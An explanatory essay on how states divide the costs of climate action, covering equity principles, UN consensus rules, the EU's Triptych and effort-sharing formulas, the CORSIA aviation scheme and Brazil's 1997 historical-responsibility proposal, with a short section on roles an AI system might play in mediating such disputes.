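# Climate burden-sharing disputes and the design of AI mediators

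## The dispute over who pays, and where an AI mediator could enter

Burden sharing means dividing the cost or effort of a common goal among the parties that have accepted it. In climate policy, the parties are states and the goal is to limit global warming. The burden includes cutting greenhouse gas emissions, coping with the warming that happens anyway, and helping poorer countries do both. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments signed in 1992, has 198 parties, so nearly every state has accepted the goal, but states have argued from the start about how to divide the burden. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can help people settle disputes of this kind. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on text and can converse, draft and reason in ordinary language.

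A common goal sets a total without settling how to divide it among countries or whether the country that cuts its emissions must also pay for the cuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* treats who cuts and who pays as separate questions, since a developing country might have a duty to build clean power stations instead of coal plants while richer countries have a duty to cover the extra cost.

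### A cost of 100 among three countries

Suppose three countries, North, Middle and South, have agreed on a programme that costs 100. North industrialised early and is rich. Middle has grown quickly in recent decades and now emits the most. South is poor and has never emitted much. The figures below are invented, and each row divides the cost on a different basis.

| Basis for the shares | North | Middle | South |
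|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Current emissions | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Each country can sincerely appeal to a respectable principle that supports its position. North pays least if shares follow current emissions, and it can argue that people should answer for what they themselves emit, in full knowledge of the harm. Middle pays least if shares follow past emissions, and it can argue that warming comes from gases that have built up over more than a century, most of them emitted elsewhere. South pays 10 if shares follow either past emissions or income, so it can cite both its small contribution to warming and its poverty.

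This is a distributive conflict because a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Moving from past to current emissions saves North 30, which Middle and South pay between them. No switch between rows makes one party better off without making another worse off, so no row is a Pareto improvement on any other.

The total, however, may not be fixed. If the cheapest cuts are in South, and the others pay for them there, the programme might cost 80 instead of 100. Divided by past emissions, that comes to 48, 24 and 8, so each country pays less. Countries can also find joint gains by trading concessions on issues they value differently. If Middle cares most about starting late and North about public reporting of emissions, each can give way on the point it minds less. But they still have to divide the 80, and they are no closer to agreeing on which row to use.

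### Five principles

An equity principle is a general claim about what makes a division fair. The most familiar is responsibility, often called "polluter pays", which holds that shares should follow past or present emissions. Håkon Sælen and Vegard Tørstad, writing for the research network Climate Strategies, counted the fairness arguments in states' negotiating documents from a three-year period before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Brazil, some other Latin American countries, China, India and Saudi Arabia appealed mostly to responsibility. The principle rests on the ordinary idea that people should answer for the damage they do, but much of the damage was done before anyone could have known about it, by people who are now dead. Defenders reply that states outlive their citizens, and that people alive today still enjoy the wealth those emissions produced. A harder objection, which also appears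 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws on the developing countries' own argument. If a poor country should not pay for emissions it needs in order to develop, perhaps today's rich countries should not pay for what they emitted while they were poor.

Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States made more than 75% of their fairness references to capability, the principle that shares should follow ability to pay, usually measured by income. Rich states probably favor this principle, even though it charges the rich, because it charges them less than historical responsibility would (50 instead of 60 for North) and also covers fast-growing economies that came late to heavy emissions. Its merits are that it works like a progressive income tax, needs no finding of guilt, and does not push poor people further into poverty. Critics object that it cuts the link between causing a problem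 and paying for it, and that it assumes the wealthy have a duty to assist others, which many people dispute.

Under the equal per capita principle, every person has the same claim to emit. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain made the classic case for it in 1991, arguing that the planet's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a global commons and so belongs equally to everyone. Campaigners and philosophers have taken up the idea, and populous countries with low emissions per head would gain most from it. But Kallbekken, Sælen and Underdal (2014), in *Equity and spectrum of mitigation commitments in the 2015 agreement*, observe that negotiators seldom pursue the equal-rights argument very far in the UN talks. The main philosophical objection is that the principle singles out one good among the many that justice might distribute. People want emissions only for the heat, food and transport they make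 possible, and equal permits may leave them with very unequal amounts of these.

Developing countries also invoke a right to develop, under which poorer countries may let their emissions grow, or refuse costly cuts, while their people lack a decent standard of living. The strongest form of this argument draws on the philosopher Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions, because it is hard to defend a rule that protects one person's luxuries by sacrificing another's basic needs. Kallbekken and colleagues read the literature as ranking needs above both responsibility and capability where basic goods are at stake. The right is harder to defend as a blanket exemption for whole countries, because poor countries have rich people, and by the time of that study developing countries already produced about 60% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. A right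 to develop also doesn't quite amount to a right to emit if somebody else will pay for the clean alternative.

Grandfathering gives each party emission rights in proportion to what it already emits. It uses the same numbers as the bottom row of the table, but to divide permits instead of the bill, so Middle, with half of current emissions, would receive half of the permits. This benefits high emitters. A demand for equal percentage cuts from a base year has much the same effect, since it leaves everyone's proportions unchanged. An essay in E-International Relations notes that both the first phase of the European Union's carbon market and the Kyoto Protocol's targets for developed countries drew on the principle. The few philosophers who defend it argue that a country built around high emissions faces higher costs to reach a given level, and so has some claim to extra emission rights. But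 the rule bases the right to keep emitting on the same emissions that caused the problem, and it holds poor countries near the low level at which they started.

### The treaty wording

UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* includes most of these ideas but does not rank them. Article 3 makes equity the basis on which states should protect the climate. It adds that their efforts should reflect their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should therefore "take the lead". The same article gives all parties a right to promote sustainable development. The preamble states that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that the share of developing countries "will grow to meet their social and development needs".

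Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states must act, but not equally, and the text leaves open how much their efforts should differ. According to the legal analysis *Fairness, equity, and justice in the Paris Agreement* (2021), the principle is an open balancing concept whose one clear requirement is that states contribute to different extents. The Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own pledges, hardly specifies the criteria for differentiating between states and does not weigh those criteria against each other.

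The convention did clearly separate developed countries from the rest by listing them in Annex I. The list covers countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1992, as well as the countries of Eastern Europe. Only states on this list took on emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The list was simple to apply, but it did not adjust as countries grew richer.

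### Why decisions need consensus

Loose wording would matter less if states could vote on its meaning. Most environmental treaties allow this as a last resort. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains why the climate convention is different. The treaty required the first Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of its member states, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft followed ordinary UN practice, in which delegates seek consensus and decide by a two-thirds vote if every effort fails. Before the meeting, held in Berlin in 1995, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. On the advice of US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel companies, they insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. Donor countries made matters worse by demanding consensus on financial decisions,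 which developing countries wanted to settle by vote.

The parties have never agreed on a voting rule. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints draft rule 42, which covers voting, in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that states have not agreed. One version allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The other requires consensus on substance, except for financial matters, which need a two-thirds vote. At every session, governments apply the rest of the draft as if they had adopted it but leave out rule 42, so they decide by consensus by default.

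The parties to the climate talks also haven't settled what consensus means. In practice it means that no one states an objection, but Depledge shows that the outcome depends heavily on who objects and who chairs the talks. Six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the talks overruled Bolivia, the only country objecting, because consensus, she said, does not mean unanimity.

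Consensus also lets states that want a stronger agreement block a weaker one. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text at COP31 in Antalya, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or raising climate finance. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, said in The New Indian Express' *Bad COP, worse COP* (2026) that "you also need consensus to change consensus", although a three-quarters majority can amend the convention itself. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed adding a voting rule by such an amendment in 2011, but each government would then have had to ratify it. The proposal never won enough support, and the parties put it on hold again at the opening of COP31, according to the blogger Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026). The Straits Times'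 *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports that the reforms the UN climate secretariat announced on 3 December leave consensus in place.

In the three-country example, the outcome depends heavily on the decision rule. If the choice is between dividing costs by past or by current emissions, Middle and South both do better under past emissions, and with a two-thirds vote they could make North pay 60. Under consensus, North can refuse, and South can likewise refuse if the others settle on current emissions. What each country can obtain then depends partly on how badly it would fare without any agreement.

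### Interests, facts and principles

Parties to a dispute over who pays may want different things, disagree about the facts, or disagree about what is fair. A mediator who mistakes one of these problems for another will offer the wrong help.

Interests and principles are hard to separate. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010), in *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations*, surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world. The support that respondents attributed to each region for various equity rules broadly matched how those rules ranked by cost to that region. This is evidence about perceived positions, which may differ from the real ones. Respondents also more often gave creditable reasons for an equity argument when their own region had made it, as Lange and colleagues reported in the 2009 working paper. Sælen and Tørstad found that, across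 more than 160 parties, the best single predictor of which principle a state invoked was whether it was on the Annex I list, rather than its historical emissions or capacity to pay. As they point out, this is still consistent with self-interest, because the list determined who had obligations.

Talk of fairness may still be more than a cover for self-interest. Surveyed delegates support several principles at once, and Kallbekken and colleagues argue that a bad deal hurts a government more at home if the public also thinks it unfair. A mediator can look for joint gains or for payments that compensate the loser when interests are the obstacle, but if the parties disagree on principle, such an offer may fail to address the objection, or even look like a bribe.

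Disputes about facts call for shared data and calculations that everyone can check, but some apparent disputes about facts are really about principles. In the figures that Kallbekken and colleagues compiled, the United States produced 27.6% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1850 and 2010, but 15.6% of all greenhouse gases between 1990 and 2010. The same change of definition raises Brazil's share from 0.9% to 4.1%. Better records can make these shares more accurate once the parties have chosen the gases and the starting year, but the choice of starting year depends on whether a country is responsible for harm it could not have foreseen. Most of the research dates sufficient knowledge of that harm to 1970 or later, and some of it favors 1990.

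Kallbekken and colleagues suggest mutual recognition for disagreement about the principles themselves. Parties accept a range of principles as legitimate, and anyone who invokes a principle must allow others to invoke it too. This makes it harder for North, say, to cite income against Middle and then dismiss the same argument when South makes it, though it does not produce a set of shares.

### Three roles for an AI system

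An AI system could enter the dispute between North, Middle and South as a mediator, an adviser or a delegate. A mediator serves all the parties and cannot impose an outcome. It might ask each country in private what it cares about most, work out what every row would cost, and draft terms for all three to consider. An adviser works for one party, which makes its own decisions. North's adviser would be doing its job if it presented the best case for current emissions and left out the rest, but a mediator that did so would have failed. An AI delegate also works for one party but acts in its place. It makes offers and may accept them, within limits the party has set. If Middle's delegate agrees to pay 40, Middle may be bound by a concession that no official there would have made.

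The roles need different safeguards. With a mediator, the parties worry about bias and leaks, such as North learning that Middle would go as high as 40. With a delegate, the main worry is how much authority it has. A system that advised North while mediating for all three would have a conflict of interest.

Applying lessons from climate negotiations between states to disputes handled by an AI mediator relies on an analogy that has to be tested. The analogy is worth taking seriously because in both settings the parties may lack a common principle of fairness, and any of them can refuse the result. But the settings also differ greatly. States bargain with the same counterparts for decades, answer to publics at home, and have no court above them that can impose a division, whereas two business partners or a divided town council may have a judge or a vote to fall back on. A method that fails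 among 198 governments could still work well between two people, and success with two people would be weak evidence that it would work among governments.

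## Hybrid formulas that were adopted: the European Union and international aviation

Governments that disagree about fairness have sometimes divided a burden by using a hybrid formula, which combines two or more principles or indicators. The best-documented case comes from the European Union's preparations for the 1997 climate conference in Kyoto. In 1996 the EU's 15 members were trying to settle a joint negotiating position. They disagreed about how far the EU should cut its emissions, whether every member should make the same percentage cut, and how much to leave to national policy. Phylipsen et al. (1998) explain in *A Triptych sectoral approach to burden differentiation* that the members could not agree on a joint target until they had settled how to divide it.

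The Netherlands was about to take over the EU's six-month rotating presidency, which set the agenda. Its environment ministry hired researchers at Utrecht University, who developed an idea from the chief Dutch negotiator, Bert Metz, into the Triptych approach. Phylipsen and Blok (2013), in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change*, give the fullest account of the method and the talks. They helped design the method and sat in the Dutch delegation to the EU's expert group, so their view of how much it mattered needs checking against other evidence.

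### Three objections, three calculations

The designers started from the objections that were blocking agreement. Countries with a lot of heavy industry said they needed more room to emit, as did countries that burned coal for electricity or had little renewable energy. Poorer countries wanted room to grow until their living standards caught up. The designers turned each objection into a category of emissions: heavy industry, power generation, and the "domestic sectors" (homes, offices, transport, farming and light industry). They then applied the same criterion to every country within each category.

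For the power sector, the formula took the forecast growth in electricity production and reduced it to allow for more efficient use. It then set minimum shares for renewables and for plants that produce heat and electricity together, and maximum shares for coal and oil, so a country that relied heavily on coal had more of it to replace. The formula used each government's plans for nuclear power unchanged.

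Heavy industry in every country had to become more efficient by the same percentage each year. This was harder for countries whose factories were already efficient, but the researchers lacked the data to give them credit for it.

In the domestic sectors, emissions per person were to converge on a common level by 2030. Since 2010 lies halfway between 1990 and 2030, a country's allowance for 2010 was the midpoint between its 1990 emissions per person and the common level, multiplied by its projected population.

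The three allowances added up to a national total. The table gives the main case for Germany and Portugal, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, from Phylipsen and Blok's published data. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Category | Germany, 1990 | Germany, 2010 | Portugal, 1990 | Portugal, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 374 | 272 | 15 | 16.8 |
| Heavy industry | 188 | 145.7 | 9 | 9.7 |
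| Domestic sectors | 423 | 352.9 | 15 | 19.6 |
| Total | 984 | 770.7 | 39 | 46.1 |
| Change | | −21.7% | | +19.4% |

In the domestic row, Germany falls from about 5.3 tonnes per person to 4.2, while Portugal rises from about 1.5 to 2.1. The proposed targets applied only to national totals, so Germany could have cut less in power and more in transport.

The calculation combined several equity principles. The domestic row moves towards equal per capita emissions. The industrial row contains a good deal of grandfathering, because a country with large steelworks keeps a large allowance. The growth forecasts reflected capability, since they were higher for poorer countries. Dessai and Michaelowa (2000), in *Burden Sharing and Cohesion Countries in European Climate Policy*, note that the researchers assumed electricity use would grow by 1.9% a year in the four poorest members and by 1% in the others.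 The calculation took no account of anything before 1990, so it left out historical responsibility. That omission would be much harder to defend in a worldwide negotiation.

The uniform criteria could still produce odd results. Sweden's power allowance rose about fivefold, from 4 to 19.9 million tonnes, presumably because the country then planned to close its nuclear reactors and the method allowed for that. CEESE's *The triptych approach* cites a 2007 study by Sijm and colleagues, who found that the method accounts for national circumstances but does not necessarily give every member the same relative cost.

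### From stickers to a proposal

In September 1996, the negotiators met in Dublin for their first session outside the formal talks. Facilitators put statements on flip charts and asked the delegates to mark their views with anonymous stickers. The colour of a sticker showed only whether it came from a member state or from the European Commission, the EU's executive. One chart dealt with whether all members should have the same target. Another listed a range of positions for Kyoto, from a 20% cut to a 20% increase.

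These delegates usually defended national positions in meetings, but the stickers showed that they agreed on much more than they had realised. They were surprised to leave Dublin with a joint position "in the order of -15%" for 2010 compared with 1990, and they accepted that national targets should differ. Analysts had already worked out what common EU policies, such as efficiency standards for appliances, could achieve at reasonable cost, which probably helped.

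The researchers presented the Triptych results at another workshop in Zeist, the Netherlands, in January 1997. When a delegate objected that the method overlooked something, the researchers could recalculate on the spot and show the effect. Delegates raised island status, sparse population, peat burning, heated lorry cabins in the Nordic countries and the printing of banknote paper. Most governments had arrived convinced that their circumstances entitled them to extra emissions, which would have left no country to accept a smaller share. By Phylipsen and Blok's account, the recalculations showed how much each circumstance mattered, and the claims of the different groups of countries turned out to be more balanced than their governments had assumed.

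The delegates at Zeist also anonymously wrote down what they thought each member state should contribute, then saw the range of answers for their own country. Each government could thus learn what the others expected of it without anyone having to accuse it in public. An AI mediator could in principle collect such estimates in confidential interviews.

The researchers did not give negotiators their spreadsheets. Phylipsen and Blok think negotiators would have adjusted the criteria until their own country came out best. That is plausible, but withholding the spreadsheets left one party in control of the tool. The Netherlands employed the analysts, chaired the talks and had its own target at stake. It does not seem to have abused this position, since it proposed a 10% cut for itself, slightly more than the 6% to 9% that the Triptych variants implied.

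At the end of the workshop, the member states asked the Dutch presidency to propose a full set of national targets. The presidency discussed its draft with each government separately and gave poorer members somewhat looser targets, offset by tighter ones for richer members. In March 1997, the environment ministers agreed on a joint position of a 15% cut in emissions.

### From the formula to the final targets

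In March, ministers approved national targets that added up to only about 10%, and they put off dividing the rest of the 15% offer. The offer depended on other developed countries making comparable commitments, so the members were partly promising cuts they might never have to make. At Kyoto the EU settled for 8%, covering six greenhouse gases, and the members had to divide the total again. They finished in June 1998 after what European Voice (1998) called "marathon talks".

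The table shows the stages of the bargaining for seven countries as percentage changes in emissions from 1990, using figures that Dessai and Michaelowa compiled. The Triptych variants cover only carbon dioxide, while the March 1997 targets cover three gases and the June 1998 targets cover six, so only large differences between the columns are informative.

| Country | Triptych variants | Dutch proposal | March 1997 | June 1998 |
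|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −17 to −30 | −30 | −25 | −21 |
| United Kingdom | −17 to −20 | −20 | −10 | −12.5 |
| France | −4 to −12 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | +5 to +26 | +5 | +5 | +4 |
| Spain | +6 to +11 | +14 | +17 | +15 |
| Greece | −2 to +2 | +5 | +30 | +25 |
| Portugal | +16 to +21 | +25 | +40 | +27 |
| EU total | −9 to −17 | −15 | −9.2 | −8 |

The formula's broad pattern survived, with large cuts for Germany and room for Spain and Portugal to increase their emissions, but many of the figures changed. Greece's target went from roughly no change to an increase of 30%, and the United Kingdom halved the cut that the Dutch had proposed for it. Dessai and Michaelowa, drawing on a study by the political scientist Lasse Ringius, report that many members, including some with a reputation for environmental leadership, asked for softer targets after seeing the proposal. Portugal and Greece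 then did the same, despite strong pressure from the richer states.

In 1998 the collective target changed little, from a 9.2% cut to 8%, but Portugal's allowed emissions growth fell by 13 percentage points and Germany's required cut shrank by 4. The researchers had updated the Triptych for the Dutch government, but the United Kingdom, which now held the presidency, did not use the results. Phylipsen and Blok say the adjustments followed opinions about who had contributed least in the earlier round, for example by moving least from its opening offer. Dessai and Michaelowa blame renewed pressure from the rich members and call the decision ultimately political. The change in the gases covered also added about 15% to Portugal's effort, compared with 1% to 3% for most of the others.

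In 2000 Dessai and Michaelowa doubted that Portugal could meet even its +27% target without stricter policies. According to the European Commission, the EU and its members met their commitments for 2008 to 2012. The 15 countries together cut their emissions by 11.7%, not counting forests or credits bought abroad. These results are weak evidence of how well the 1998 division matched each country's circumstances. Targets that allowed emissions to rise had looked lenient but became tight when economies grew faster than forecast, while Germany benefited from cheap cuts and an economic slump in the former East. A deep recession also held down emissions across Europe during the compliance period.

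### How much the formula contributed

Before the workshops, the members' best offers added up to a cut of 3%. In March 1997 they accepted targets that added up to about 10%. Most of the countries whose offers had fallen short of the Triptych figure improved them by around 10 percentage points, and Ireland improved its offer by 20, but Greece, France and Portugal barely changed theirs. Börner (2007), in *Greenhouse gas burden sharing within the European Union*, calls the Triptych the basis of the agreement. Researchers at CICERO in Norway and ECN in the Netherlands later rated it the best of the burden-sharing methods they compared. Delegates could also understand how it worked, whereas they could not follow the economic models of the time and distrusted their results.

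The order of events weakens the claim that the formula caused the agreement. In Dublin, the delegates accepted different national targets and a figure of about 15%, four months before they saw any Triptych results. In 1998 they reached a second agreement without using the formula.

The EU also had advantages that most groups of states lack. The member holding the presidency had a recognised right to draft a compromise. The governments had already agreed, as general EU policy, that poorer members should catch up with richer ones. Since 1994 they had paid for this partly through the Cohesion Fund, which finances environmental and transport projects in members with incomes below 90% of the EU average. Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain qualified. Ringius was surprised that nobody bargained over side payments during the climate talks. Dessai and Michaelowa suggest that the available cohesion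 money acted as a "hidden side payment", which is a reasonable conjecture, although they offer no evidence that any government agreed because of the money.

Institutions and funds can't be the whole explanation either, because the members had both in early 1996 and were still deadlocked. Over the following months, the Kyoto deadline drew closer, the workshops took place and the Triptych figures arrived, and we can't separate their effects from a single case. Phylipsen and Blok give most of the credit to the way the calculations fitted into the negotiations, and they count the EU's institutions and shared funds among the conditions for success.

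Attempts to use the Triptych method elsewhere provide a rough comparison. Canada's national government brought Triptych results into its talks with the provinces about dividing the country's Kyoto target, but rich provinces with carbon-heavy economies resisted so strongly that the talks went no further. Shared national institutions and long-standing payments to poorer provinces were not enough to produce an agreement. In China, researchers adapted the method in 2010 and 2011 to divide a national energy-saving target among provinces. The government took some ideas from it but used its own, less transparent method, which sorted provinces into five groups with targets between 10% and 18%. The provinces then bargained hard over the result. Spain and Italy also showed interest in Triptych. A worldwide version grew to seven categories of emissions and competed with many other formulas.

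None of these analyses became the basis for actual targets. Phylipsen and Blok point out that the analysts never worked alongside negotiators from all the parties, and that the parties who stood to lose often rejected the idea of unequal shares. Phylipsen and Blok helped design the method, so their explanation of its failure calls for some caution, but the Canadian case fits it. On this evidence, a formula like the Triptych can probably help parties who already accept that their shares should differ, by correcting exaggerated claims and giving them a starting point for bargaining. There is no sign that using one would lead a powerful party to accept that principle.

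### Sharing by income, from 2008 to the rules after 2030

By the time the EU divided its 2020 target, it had 27 members and a common carbon market, the Emissions Trading System. The market covered power stations and heavy industry across the whole EU, so two of the Triptych's three categories dropped out of the national targets. Those targets now covered mostly transport, buildings, farming and waste. The EU calls the division of these remaining emissions "effort sharing".

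The European Commission compared four ways to divide emissions cuts among member states. Requiring equal percentage cuts, or making cuts wherever they were cheapest, would have placed disproportionate costs on the poorer members. Equal emissions per person would have given some countries targets they could not reach. The Commission therefore based the shares on income. Under its 2008 proposal, Bulgaria, the poorest member, could emit 20% more in 2020 than in 2005, while the richest, such as Luxembourg and Ireland, had to emit 20% less. A country with average income had to cut by 12%, and the others fell in between according to their GDP per person. A country halfway between Bulgaria and the average could emit 4% more.

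The formula appears to be based only on capability, but its 2005 base year introduced some grandfathering by favouring countries whose emissions had grown a lot since 1990. Measured against 1990, the proposed targets for Austria, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain were increases. The Commission had a technical reason for choosing 2005, since separate data for the sectors outside the carbon market did not exist for earlier years. Phylipsen and Blok also regard the choice as clever politics, because it helped the countries that were struggling with their Kyoto targets and were therefore most likely to object. It is debatable whether rewarding those countries for struggling was fair.

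The members dealt with money more openly than in 1997. Most of the revenue from selling carbon permits would go to members in proportion to their 2005 emissions, but the Commission set aside 10% for poorer members with good growth prospects. Eastern European governments still worried about the costs, as the negotiations took place during the financial crisis. The members kept the income formula unchanged but, as concessions, allowed more use of foreign emission credits and gave industry more free permits. They adopted the package in December 2008. This fits the view that governments accept a formula more easily as part of a larger bargain.

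The EU still based its members' 2030 targets mainly on income. A 2018 regulation required cuts of 0% to 40% from 2005 levels and adjusted richer members' targets to account for costs. A 2023 revision raised the range to between 10% and 50%, so even Bulgaria now has to cut its emissions. The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* projects that these sectors will cut their emissions by about 38.5% by 2030, just short of the EU-wide target of 40%.

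The EU has not agreed on a division for the years after 2030. It has adopted a binding target to cut its net emissions by 90% by 2040, but the national targets stop in 2030 and, as Scriba (2026) points out in *Neuer Würzburger Bericht*, are not designed to reach it. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on national targets and flexibilities for 2040 target* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a public consultation in February and planned legislative proposals for the last quarter of the year. The consultation covered the role of national targets and whether countries could count international credits towards the 2040 goal, according to EU Reporter's *Climate change* (2026). The Commission proposed changes to the carbon market in July, but in November it reported that it was still developing the wider framework for the next decade. Parliament and the member states must agree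 to any new division, so the formula used since 2008 is open to negotiation again.

### A worldwide formula for airlines

International aviation is a test of whether a hybrid formula needs the backing of a body like the EU. In 2016 the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). It requires airlines to offset emissions above a baseline by buying credits for emission cuts elsewhere. Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of 2019 emissions.

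The dispute was about which airlines should pay for the growth. Established airlines that were growing slowly stood to gain if each paid for its own growth. Fast-growing airlines, many of them from developing countries, preferred to spread the cost over the whole sector. CORSIA's formula combines the two:

*credits owed = airline's emissions × (S × sector growth + I × airline's own growth)*

S and I are weights that add up to 100%, and growth means the fraction of current emissions that lies above the baseline. Suppose that an established airline and a newcomer now emit 100 units each, and that their baselines are 100 and 50. Together they are 50 units above their combined baseline of 150, so sector growth is 50 out of 200, or 25%. With all the weight on sector growth, each airline owes 25 credits. With all the weight on individual growth, the established airline owes nothing and the newcomer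 owes 50. Any mixture of the weights yields 50 credits in total, so the choice of weights affects only how the credits are divided between the airlines.

ICAO's original plan gave all the weight to the sector's growth through 2029, then gave an airline's individual growth a weight of at least 20% from 2030 and at least 70% from 2033. In 2022 the states cut the weight of individual growth to zero until 2033 and 15% from then until the scheme ends in 2035. With the 15% weight, the established airline in the example would owe 21.25 credits and the newcomer 28.75, compared with 7.5 and 42.5 at the original 70%. CORSIA therefore divides the cost among airlines in proportion to their current emissions until 2033, when the hybrid formula takes effect.

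The scheme treats countries differently mainly through its timetable. States could choose whether to join the pilot phase from 2021 to 2023 and the first phase from 2024 to 2026. From 2027 participation becomes compulsory for states with more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, and for the states with the most traffic that together account for 90% of it. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries remain exempt unless they volunteer. The scheme covers a route only if the states at both ends take part, and it then applies the same rule to every airline on that route, whatever its nationality. This lets poorer countries stay out without giving their airlines an advantage over competitors on the same route.

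States can evidently adopt a burden-sharing formula worldwide without an equivalent of the Cohesion Fund, since CORSIA has none, but the comparison with the EU is weak. CORSIA's obligations were light from the start, and they fall on airlines, which can pass on part of the cost to passengers. Airlines owed nothing during the pilot phase, because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline, and for 2024 they owed credits for about 15% of their covered emissions. China, India and Brazil stayed out of both voluntary phases, but the rules require all three to take part in the compulsory phase, which begins in January 2027. Airlines have until the end of January 2028 to hand in their credits for 2024 to 2026.

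## The failed search for a worldwide formula, 1997 to 2013

In May 1997, two months after the EU's environment ministers agreed on their joint position for Kyoto, Brazil proposed that each industrialised country cut its emissions in proportion to how much it had warmed the planet. Unlike the Triptych, this formula was based on historical responsibility. Negotiators at Kyoto bargained over targets instead, and by 2013 the parties to the climate convention had still not agreed on a formula for dividing emission cuts.

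### Brazil's proposal

The first COP, in Berlin in 1995, had called for a protocol with emission targets for the developed countries listed in Annex I. Some of these countries wanted all Annex I countries to cut emissions by the same percentage from 1990 levels. In a submission in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), Brazil objected that this flat rate would penalise countries that had kept their emissions low before 1990. It also argued that one year's emissions are a poor measure of responsibility, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Kuwait's burning oil wells, for example, produced enormous emissions for a short time but had a negligible effect on the climate.

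Brazil's calculation estimated how much of each gas remained in the air, and then how much warming it had caused:

*concentration now = C × the sum of past emissions, each multiplied by e^(−age/τ)*

*warming now = β × the sum of the concentrations in every year so far*

Here τ is the time a gas takes to decay, and C and β are constants that Brazil fitted to a more detailed climate model. The calculation gives carbon dioxide a decay time of 140 years, so about 80% of what countries emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020. Methane's decay time is about 12 years, so only 8% would remain. A tonne of carbon dioxide from 1900 counts for more than a tonne from 1980 because it has had longer to trap heat, which is why the method assigns so much responsibility to countries that industrialised early.

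Brazil proposed that the developed countries as a group hold their emissions at the 1990 level until 2000 and then cut them to 30% below that level by 2020. Each country's share of the reduction would equal its share of the warming the group had caused. A country that had caused 20% of the warming would owe 20% of the reduction, even if it now produced only 10% of the group's emissions. Brazil accepted that negotiators might then adjust the results for special circumstances.

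A country that exceeded its limit could buy unused allowances from another developed country. Otherwise it would pay a fine, equivalent to about $10 per tonne of carbon, into a "clean development fund" for projects in developing countries. Developing countries could claim money from the fund in proportion to their own contribution to warming. The largest emitters among them could therefore claim the most, because Brazil wanted the money to go where it would cut emissions most. The rule offered little to very poor countries that had emitted hardly anything.

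The formula's results depended heavily on what it counted, even though it looked objective. Brazil's own carbon dioxide figures, in percent, show how the split between the two groups of countries changes with the measure.

| Measure | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 75 | 25 |
| Concentration in 1990 | 79 | 21 |
| Warming by 1990 | 88 | 12 |
| Warming by 2010 (projected) | 83 | 17 |
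| Warming by 2020 (projected) | 80 | 20 |

Brazil projected that developing countries' annual emissions would match those of developed countries in 2037, but that their contribution to warming would not match until 2162.

The start date mattered even more for the division among the developed countries. If the count began in 1990 and ignored the gases already in the air, Brazil's formula gave the same result as the flat rate it was meant to replace. But Brazil had figures for individual countries only from 1950, so it estimated earlier emissions by extending each country's growth between 1950 and 1973 backwards.

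The choice of gases and sources had a similar effect. Brazil wanted the targets to cover carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, but it illustrated the two groups' shares using only carbon dioxide from energy and cement. Adding methane gives less weight to emissions from the distant past, because little of the methane emitted then remains in the atmosphere. Brazil said its method could easily include changes in land use, such as deforestation, but a worldwide version would have required a decision on whether to count them, and Brazil had a large stake in that decision.

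The original method also overstated developed countries' contribution to both concentrations and warming, according to a later evaluation for the convention's scientific advisory body, reported in edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to c02 increases*. One possible reason is that the second equation adds up heat without letting any escape, so the warming from old emissions never fades. Brazil revised the method, and the advisory body's chairman commended the work in draft conclusions (UNFCCC, *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*, 1999). Researchers continued to study the method, but countries did not use it to set targets.

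The fund survived in a different form. At Kyoto the United States unexpectedly supported the idea, and it became the Clean Development Mechanism, under which developed countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. In *A Brazilian Proposal*, Qaiyum accused the industrialised countries of perverting Brazil's plan to suit themselves. The accusation has some basis, because Brazil's plan would have penalised countries for missing their targets, while the mechanism gave them a cheaper way to meet those targets.

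### Kyoto's bargained targets

Brazil's formula was one of many. *Burden Differentiation* (Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal, 2000) collected 17 proposals for unequal targets from the negotiations around Kyoto and sorted them into eight groups. France, Switzerland and the EU wanted emissions per person to converge. Poland, Russia, Estonia and South Korea proposed criteria based on income. Australia and Iran, both large fossil fuel producers, wanted allowances for countries that depend on those fuels. Norway and Iceland combined several criteria in one formula.

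None of these proposals determined the outcome. The developed countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% by 2008 to 2012. In a set of slides titled *Responsibility and Climate Change*, José Miguez of Brazil's science ministry complained that there had been no attempt to find an objective criterion. But in *Fair Compromise in a Morally Complex World* (2001), the philosopher Benito Müller calculated that about three quarters of the countries with targets had agreed to levels between 6% and 8% below their 1990 emissions. This was close to a flat rate, and so to grandfathering.

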